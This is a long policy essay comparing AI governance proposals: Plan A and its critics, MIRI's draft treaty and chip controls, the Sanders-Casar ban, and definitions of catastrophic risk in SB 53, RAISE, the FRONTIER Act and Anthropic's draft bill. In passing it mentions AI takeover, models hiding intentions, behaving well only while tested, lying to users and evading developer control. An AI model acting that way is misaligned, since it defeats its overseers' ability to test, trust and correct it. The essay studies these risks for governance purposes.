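Richard Ngo, who advised on the writing of Plan A, calls it an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. He complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, reports that many readers had this trouble. The most important case is the handover to AI systems in 2040. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to such an abrupt change. The survey reports that the authors would prefer a slower one too. If so, the ending that readers take for the goal is partly a concession to realism, which is a serious flaw in a document meant to show people what to aim for.

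Ngo advised removing all dates after the deal, since the right pace depends on how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for. He also disputes the idea that the US and China are bound to race. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious, and he worries that safety advocates who treat a race as the default make one more likely.

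Kokotajlo has moved somewhat closer to Ngo's position on domestic politics. He told Lawfare that he possibly regretted writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. Domestic rules might be easier to pass, and they would make a deal more likely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out the same week, tentatively proposes some. One option, as Hamamoto describes it, would require companies to reserve perhaps 70% of their computing power for outside customers, leaving less for automating AI research.

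Within a month of publishing Plan A, its authors were rethinking the order of its first big steps. This is some evidence that they treat the plan as a draft, as they say they do. It is also roughly what Krier would have predicted about a step-by-step plan.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn thinks Plan A has too little detail where it matters most. Plan A explains how the US and Chinese governments could watch each other's data centers and, if necessary, cripple them, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too.

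1a3orn contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members can settle disputes through a procedure instead of raw power. Without a similar procedure, governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly accept a better proposal. The author added that even unstructured bargaining would improve on the present situation if everyone could see the research.

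This objection applies to comprehensive plans in general. Two governments can share a picture of a good future and still disagree about the next step. Constitutions mostly specify procedures in detail and describe the future they aim for only vaguely.

1a3orn also doubts that China would want the deal. The American lead in AI models was perhaps eight months in July 2026, and China led in batteries, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders might not think they needed rescuing. The author who replied agreed that this would weaken the case.

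Plan A would also limit private use of AI. People could use the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a guarantee that AI companies keep no record of their conversations, and the equivalent of 100 billion, a million times as much, without any such guarantee. 1a3orn finds this alarming in a world where people run their businesses and political campaigns with AI. The author answered that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that the alternatives would probably lead to worse surveillance.

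### Disagreements of fact and of method

Some of these disputes are about how fast AI will change the world. Krier does not expect 50% growth in 2032. He thinks Plan A jumps too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and able to replace almost all workers. Ngo wrote in July 2026 that AI's effects on the world had been underwhelming compared with its test scores. He guesses that in ten to twenty years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That change would still be extremely rapid by historical standards, but it would give governments more time than Plan A predicts.

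Hamamoto cites the authors' own grading of *AI 2027*, the forecast they published in 2025. Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and by August 2026 they put it at 70% to 90%. They overestimated the pace, but not by much, so their forecasts of AI capabilities deserve to be taken seriously. This record is much weaker evidence for their forecasts of economic growth, which mostly concern the 2030s and depend on factories, laws and customers as well as on AI.

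One of the authors suspects that Krier doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and that nearly everything else follows from this. A commenter objected that a person can expect superintelligence and still doubt that it will spread quickly through the economy. In the earlier worked example, this is a disagreement about *s*, the probability that the chance to act disappears while lawmakers wait.

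Even if Krier and Kokotajlo agreed about speed, they would still disagree about method. Krier distrusts detailed scenarios because they fix some assumptions in place and make a story seem more coherent than it is. Kokotajlo recommends them because people who write out step by step how a proposal would work, a practice he calls scenario scrutiny, often find that it fails. He and his coauthors say this kept happening to their own ideas, which looked good alone but contradicted something else in the story.

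Writing a scenario can expose a contradiction, but a scenario without contradictions may still be very unlikely. Kokotajlo thinks that people who want to muddle through should describe what that would look like, and this seems a fair request of anyone who favors a narrow law. They could describe the ten years after the law passes, including who deals with the harms it doesn't cover, without adopting a plan for the world.

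### Survival without a good future

*Better Futures*, a series of essays by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the research group Forethought published in 2025, goes further than Plan A. It argues that a world that avoids every catastrophe could still lose most of its possible value. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10% of the value it could. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

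Moorhouse and MacAskill put the figure as low as 10% for a world without disasters because they think a future could go well in most ways and still go badly wrong in one that matters enormously. For example, people might live in comfort while mistreating vast numbers of conscious digital minds. The value of such a future is more like a product of several factors than a sum. If there were five factors and each reached half its potential, the value would be only about 3% of the maximum. They also doubt that people will reliably converge on the right values, or get close enough by bargaining.

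Similarly, Lifland estimates that Plan A has a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and a 42% chance of leading to a great future, which leaves about a 30% chance that AI does not take over but the future still isn't great.

The best reply is that today's planners are likely to fix the wrong values. If a very good future is a small target, they will probably miss it too, and a plan that succeeds could make their mistake permanent. An American government that had fixed its values forever in 1800 would have kept slavery. Plan A would allow years of research and debate about which values to give AI systems, and Scott Alexander expects countries to choose their own or leave the choice to companies and individuals. But in Hamamoto's summary, people have handed over so much by 2040 that they could not shut it all down if they wanted to, which ends the reversibility that Kokotajlo listed as a principle.

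The size of a problem also doesn't determine what lawmakers should do about it. They know of some ways to make a pandemic less likely, but nobody knows which bill would raise the value of the far future from 10% to 11%.

Even if lawmakers decline to plan the future, a company or a ruler with a sufficiently powerful AI could close it off by locking in everyone's values. Much of MacAskill's practical advice aims to prevent this by stopping anyone from using AI to seize power and by delaying irreversible decisions. Supporters of a narrow law could accept this advice without planning a good future, but they would need to add a permanent seizure of power to their list of worst outcomes. A threshold in deaths and dollars, like the RAISE bill's, could miss a takeover in which nobody died.

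### Losing influence without a disaster

The slow route that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to add to such a list, since it may contain no single event for a law to forbid. They begin by observing that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can refuse or quit, which gives them influence even between elections.

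Once AI does the work, this influence shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily, as some oil-rich governments can. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. Each step may be legal and even popular. For example, an insurer that replaces its claims staff with cheaper software causes no deaths and may lower its prices.

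A supporter of narrow laws can reply that ordinary politics handles slow, visible changes best. Legislators can watch wages and tax receipts and adjust the law without a design for 2040. The forecast may also be wrong, since *Why do we need social singularity?* found gaps in its mechanisms. This reply works as long as the warning signs appear while people still have influence. If they appear later, legislators may have little reason to listen to the voters who want them to act.

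A comprehensive plan may not solve this problem. By the late 2030s in Plan A, fewer than one American in five has a job, and most people depend on a government dividend funded by fees on computing power and robots. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people depend on institutions that no longer need them. Plan A expresses the hope that transparency, competition among many AI companies and trustworthy AI advisers would keep governments responsive, but its own figures give some reason to doubt this. In 2035, when the American dividend is about $1 million, people in the rest of the world receive an average of $9,000. Plan A acknowledges that this is unfair and calls it "a concession to political reality".

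## How large a law the prevention of extinction would take

A law meant only to prevent extinction can leave out most of what Plan A covers, including the dividends and the jobs. It might still have to be enormous, because how small a keyhole intervention can be depends on the problem it has to fix.

### Yudkowsky's case for international law

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that no national law could be enough. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years.

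Yudkowsky starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control an AI far more intelligent than people. Like Kokotajlo, he thinks such an AI might hide its intentions until it was too late for anyone to learn from the mistake. It could also kill everyone in the world, whichever country it was in. He would let customers decide whether to use products that endanger only themselves, and let cities or countries make their own rules about cigarette smoke, which harms bystanders. But he thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet needs a treaty.

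When the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added limits on chip exports. The proposal was probably the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt construction until Congress protects the public from AI.

Yudkowsky thinks nearly everything in the industry is replaceable except the chips. If the head of Google DeepMind refused to continue, Google would appoint someone else. If Google closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. But Nvidia can't make enough specialized chips to meet demand. Yudkowsky would therefore gather these chips in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision.

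The treaty would need force behind it. Yudkowsky thinks its members should destroy an unmonitored data center with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails, even in North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs. He wants governments to announce this policy clearly in advance, so that nobody starts a war by misjudging them. He opposes violence by individuals, partly because it would frighten the public and leave the rest of the industry running.

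His claim that partial measures achieve almost nothing rules out smaller laws. Stopping one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but in his view stopping 5% of AI research only means that everyone dies slightly later. This follows if superintelligence is sure to be fatal whenever it arrives, but extra time is worth something if researchers have some chance of learning to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If, purely for illustration, each extra year of research raised the chance of survival by one percentage point, six months would add half a point, or save 40 million lives on average. A law with that effect would be well worth passing, though it would leave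 nearly all of the danger in place.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team, which includes Scher and Abecassis, published a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first and govern it by unanimous consent, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* gives its primary purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. The main limits are these:

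| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training on less than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training on 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance approval, then monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model on more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training on more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

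The ban would begin well below the frontier. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, starting with GPT-4, and new models could use less than a tenth as much. Companies could keep running their existing models. The lower limit on further training is presumably meant to stop them from making those models much stronger. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

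Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. So someone could break the ban with an unmonitored cluster, but only very slowly.

Better algorithms could eliminate this margin of safety. If the same ability took a tenth of the compute, the two years would shrink to about ten weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute they require, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to train a model across scattered computers. An international technical body could ban such work or allow it under review. Work on medical diagnosis or industrial automation would stay legal. One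 precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

Inspectors can't easily see what researchers are thinking about, so most of the treaty's machinery concerns hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, and most AI chips depend on the same three companies. Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC uses. The controls would work roughly as follows:

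1. Governments find the existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies.
2. They move every cluster above the limit into monitored facilities.
3. Inspectors monitor the chip factories, and the technical body approves each sale of new chips.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. If they can't tell, the facility has to close.
5. A country that suspects cheating can demand an answer within five days and an inspection at short notice. Sanctions may follow and, as a last resort, a cyberattack or military strike on the facility.

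Each part is needed because the others would fail without it. A training limit would not last without limits on research, and neither would satisfy the United States or China without inspections. A treaty about a single danger therefore ends up regulating university computing facilities.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and there would be some openings for authoritarian rule. They consider a race to superintelligence worse. They think the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but models trained at the limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time it takes effect, so the limit would have to be stricter the longer governments wait.

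The halt would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Someone would have to define "safely" but would not have to design the society that comes afterward.

### The Sanders bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

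The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and clear rules. After that, every developer or seller of advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, calls "the corporate death penalty".

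How much the bill would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. In the early summary, the term included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the early definition, the ban could arguably have covered a product that was already on sale. In the later text, as Stan reports it, a system counts as superintelligence only if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

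According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar also said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One such characteristic is the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users, so the bill, read literally, might ban many ordinary chatbots.

The bill is much too small by Yudkowsky's standard, because it binds only the United States. It would require the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would start without them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and might accept a temporary pause of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Some people inside the industry support the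 bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a personal statement in which Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it and called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

### How intrusive chip controls would be

Plan A also depends on controlling chips, because the United States and China would each need to know where the other's chips are. Several critics called such controls an "Orwellian dystopia". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies that they are mostly ordinary regulation.

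Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train models would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either the United States or China could stop the chips remotely at any time.

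| | MIRI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries bound at first | United States and China | United States | United States and China |
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Pause from 10²⁵ operations | A ceiling on capabilities that rises over time |
| Control of chips | Monitored facilities for clusters above 16 H100s | Export controls as one possible tool | Registration, inspection, remote shutdown |
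| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Permanent ban; pause until new rules exist | About a decade |

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares Plan A's controls with the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies handling them also have to register, accept inspections and guard against theft. The rules annoy doctors and patients and contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people outside the trade never notice the rules. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are. He expects chips to cost perhaps a few percent more, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

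The percentiles are guesses. In a footnote, Alexander gives his own estimates as the 40th percentile for the present burden and the 75th for the future one. A chip expert's estimates are the 20th and 95th, and an AI model's are the 60th and 97th. The estimates vary more for the present burden than for the future one.

Plan A would leave ordinary computers mostly unrestricted. Laptops don't contain AI chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000, and training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A might limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. It would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030. Alexander counts this as a real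 loss of freedom.

He also points out that the Trump administration adopted chip rules in January 2026 that hardly anybody noticed. By his account, chipmakers must verify who their customers are and show that those customers verify theirs. They must certify the physical security of the places where the chips end up and send the chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests. They must also certify that customers won't disclose the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of models trained on the chips without informing the government.

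These rules are good evidence that a government can impose a lot of paperwork on chip sales without alarming the public. They are weaker evidence about remote shutdown or inspections of what a data center is running, since Alexander's list includes neither. His comparison with Xanax is also weaker evidence about those two measures, and it offers little support for MIRI's draft, which would ban some research and regulate much smaller clusters.

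Nuclear treaties, which MIRI used as a model, are also an imperfect comparison. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips directly process their users' work, much of which is both legitimate and private. No known method can observe only the dangerous uses, so strict controls would involve observing a lot of harmless activity.

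MIRI's draft would require a simpler distinction, at least at first. Inspectors would need to tell whether chips are training a new model or running a finished one, not what each customer wants from it. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections needed, but engineers still have to develop them. The distinction is also getting harder to draw. In much of today's training, a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever worked, so a large part of the computing consists of running the model.

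Whoever supervised the world's AI chips would have power over everyone who depended on them. A ruler could use that power to cut off opponents and stay in office, and if this led to a permanent dictatorship, it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think their agreement carries less of this risk than the current race does. Alexander argues that Plan A would spread power, because companies would have to publish their algorithms, so many others could build equally good models. But he worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models and leave out the duty to publish. Nobody can say precisely which risk is larger, and the answer probably depends on which governments are in charge when the controls begin.

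### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom described a general form of this problem in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has been black, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely. To avoid it, the world would have to become far better at stopping individuals and small groups from doing harm, and at getting countries to solve global problems together.

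Bostrom's best-known example is a nuclear bomb that people could make at home using only glass, metal and a source of electricity. Real nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce, so governments can concentrate on a small number of facilities. A law against the homemade bomb could be one sentence long, but the police would have to watch every home to enforce it.

How large a law must be to prevent extinction depends largely on how many people can cause it. As long as frontier training needs thousands of chips, regulators can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. As algorithms improve, they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Someone who wants the state to stay out of people's lives therefore has a reason to support strict controls early, while there are few places to inspect. This conflicts with the advice to regulate little until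 the danger is clear.

The hypothesis leaves open whether superintelligence is a black ball. Bostrom presented the urn as a way to think about policy. He also recognized that the surveillance needed to stabilize a vulnerable world could support tyranny.

### Whether a weak law helps a stronger one

Even if only something like MIRI's agreement would be enough to prevent extinction, its supporters still have to decide what to do about bills like SB 53. A weak law by itself can probably reduce the danger from misaligned AI only slightly, so its value depends largely on whether it makes a stronger law more likely.

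A minimal law that required published safety tests and incident reports and protected whistleblowers could bring a frightening event to light and persuade governments to act. Officials also can't limit large training runs until they know who is conducting them. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with modest steps. The United States and China would start to track chips at home, share a little information and promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would agree on binding limits only after they had begun to test ways of verifying compliance.

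A weak law could also get in the way of a stronger one. Legislators may decide that they have dealt with AI and move on. Campaigners who spend a year on a small bill lose a year they could have spent on a larger one, although they give up very little by publicly supporting SB 53, since it was not competing with a stronger bill. An incident frightening enough to prompt a stronger law may also never become public, because companies can fail to notice it, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over.

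Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that weak rules can do harm if lawmakers pass nothing stronger. Their examples are transparency, efforts to reduce bias, ethics codes and giving individuals more control over their data. They say such rules offer "the illusion of protection" while the harms continue and come to seem normal. Lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some systems should exist at all. The evidence comes mainly from about thirty years of privacy law, during which companies turned procedural duties into box-checking and kept business models based on surveillance.

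Hartzog and colleagues are concerned with bias, privacy and manipulation, but their worry could also apply to extinction. A company that has published the required safety framework can tell the public that it follows the law, which may make its next, more dangerous model look acceptable. The worry applies most strongly to laws that rely on transparency alone. It doesn't count against transparency as part of a larger program, such as the one Hartzog and colleagues favor, which would add duties of loyalty and care toward users and outright bans on the most dangerous designs.

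There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. Strict laws have followed some weak ones but not others, and where they did, a shift in public opinion may have produced both. Psychologists have studied the question on a much smaller scale by testing whether people who agree to a minor request become more likely to agree to a major one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of these experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Even a consistent effect might not apply to legislatures, whose members bargain and face elections.

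With so little evidence about political momentum, it makes sense to ask which parts of a weak law a stronger one could reuse. A register of large chip clusters would help any later government that wanted to limit training, even if it changed nobody's mind. A published safety framework would help much less, because inspectors couldn't use it to locate the chips. The January 2026 rules, which the administration adopted as part of a plan to sell chips to China, already supply some of the information such a register would need.

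## How statutes and bills define the worst harms

Even a narrow law has to specify which disasters it covers, which companies it binds and what they must do. California, New York and Illinois have shown that this is possible, but it is harder to judge whether their wording would cover the disasters people worry about. That depends on a few clauses that are easy to overlook.

### Six texts

Most of the American texts share one definition of the worst harms. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the statute known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

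- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds came out of bargaining. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The final version is stricter on this point, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

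New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) then adopted California's definition almost word for word, and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly opens its definition the same way.

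Two federal proposals also use California's numbers. The first is the U.S. House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. The second is a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs describing the draft as a translation of the company's earlier policy framework into legislative language. That framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), is the source for the draft's coverage in the table below.

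*SB 1047*, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The European Union's AI Act gives no number either, and its "systemic risk" is far broader than catastrophic harm in the American sense. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| Text | Harm threshold | Coverage | Main duties | Sanction |
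|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Take reasonable care; write and follow a safety plan | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Models trained on over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
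| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but report within 72 hours and register with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No number | Models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
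| FRONTIER Act | As in SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with three tiers of company | As in SB 53, plus yearly audits; licensed outside verifiers for the largest companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | As in SB 53, and the risk must be imminent | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Outside evaluation of models and practices | A federal court can block the model |

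The penalties differ far more than the harm thresholds. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $600 million and California's is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million while considering SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

### What the threshold does

The threshold in SB 53 mainly determines what companies have to write about. No clause forbids a company from causing a catastrophe. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't publish the required documents, doesn't report an incident, misleads the public about its safety practices or breaks its own framework. The developer chooses the capability thresholds in that framework. A court therefore mostly has to decide whether the company did what it promised, which is much easier than deciding how dangerous a model is. But a company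 can comply with the law by following a weak framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that modest approaches that mirror industry practice have become law, while the most demanding ones have not.

Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers to limit when the government can block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could do so only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded California's numbers, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to prove this to a federal court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan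 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

A requirement that harm be imminent is hard to meet for this kind of danger. A model that can help a terrorist build a weapon is dangerous for as long as it is available, but there may be no day when anyone can show that an attack is about to happen.

The FRONTIER Act also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", but defines it as one that is "present or impending". That definition applies to the risk, so the disaster itself may still be far off. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without going to court first. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at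 which the secretary would have to justify the order.

This gives the government more power than Anthropic's draft does. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the Secretary of Commerce. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them on everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state law.

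A similar threshold can even protect developers. Under SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). A company would then be safer from lawsuits after a very large disaster than after a moderate one. A bill that mentions only the worst harms may therefore limit liability for them, so readers have to check what the bill does once the threshold is met.

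### Coverage by model, use or company

Lawmakers can define coverage by the model, by its use, or by the company that makes it. The European rules for systemic risk mostly define coverage by the model, with training compute as the proxy. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and favor simple ones that people can apply in advance and outsiders can check. A compute threshold is simple and people can apply it in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to check because the developer keeps the records.

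Use-based rules cover activities such as sorting job applications, regardless of who built the software. They work best when the user is a known organization that wants to obey the law, such as an employer that can test its hiring software for bias. A terrorist would ignore a requirement to file a risk assessment, so for the worst harms, the developer may be the last person in the chain who will take a precaution because a law requires it. The FRONTIER Act follows this distinction between developers and users. It would override state laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk, but it would let states keep regulating the people and businesses that use AI.

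Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for company-based coverage in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They say many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole. For example, it may protect its models poorly against theft, or use an unreleased model for research without supervising it properly. Rules that apply to each model separately are poorly suited to these risks. Financial regulators similarly supervise banks as institutions, because they can't judge whether a bank is sound from a single loan.

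Ball and Ramakrishnan would identify the companies by something like their total spending on AI research and development. This would cover a few very large developers, exempt start-ups and universities, and still work if the large developers changed how they build AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think technical proxies become less reliable over time because a model's abilities depend less and less on the size of one training run. Developers now get much of the improvement from later training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

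Most of the American statutes and bills combine approaches. Under SB 53, compute determines who counts as a frontier developer, and revenue determines which of them must publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, the first of which imposes some duties on every frontier developer. Further duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the heaviest begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

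Whether a rule covers a developer can depend on whether it tests revenue, spending, or both. A laboratory could raise $8 billion from investors, spend it on training one enormous model, and sell nothing. With no revenue, it wouldn't be a "large" developer under SB 53 and wouldn't have to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier, because a company has to pass both a revenue test and a spending test to reach a higher one. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, because either revenue or spending is enough. This laboratory might be the most dangerous of all, since it would have no customers who could notice problems with its models.

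Once a company publishes a model's weights, or thieves steal them, people outside the company can run and modify the model. A rule for large companies doesn't cover those people, and better drafting can't fix that. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and may require another law.

### When a proxy drifts

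Courts and agencies apply the proxy even if it no longer indicates danger, so a law can end up missing dangerous models and covering harmless ones.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, which is SB 53's threshold, would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and under 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The statute would then not apply to a developer building that model, but it would still cover all the bigger models that the largest companies kept training, many of them for routine products.

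Companies can also weaken a proxy on purpose. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and any later training that the developer applies to the model. It doesn't mention the compute behind a second, larger model whose answers the developer uses as training data, a technique called distillation. A developer could argue that a small model stays below the limit even if most of its abilities came from a much larger one. A court might disagree, but little in the definition would support the court.

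Thresholds based on revenue or spending can also become outdated, since inflation alone slowly lowers their real value. A company might also move its most dangerous research into a separate firm, which is why SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up the revenue of affiliates. Still, it is harder for a company to hide a billion dollars of spending from its accountants than to keep a training run just below a limit, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's proxy is probably more reliable.

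The usual remedy is to let someone update the number, and the texts differ a lot on who may do so:

- Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model. But Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stresses that only a new law could have changed the $100 million exemption.
- Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides.
- In the European Union, the Commission can change the compute threshold in either direction, and can designate a model that falls below it.
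- Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds but never lower them.

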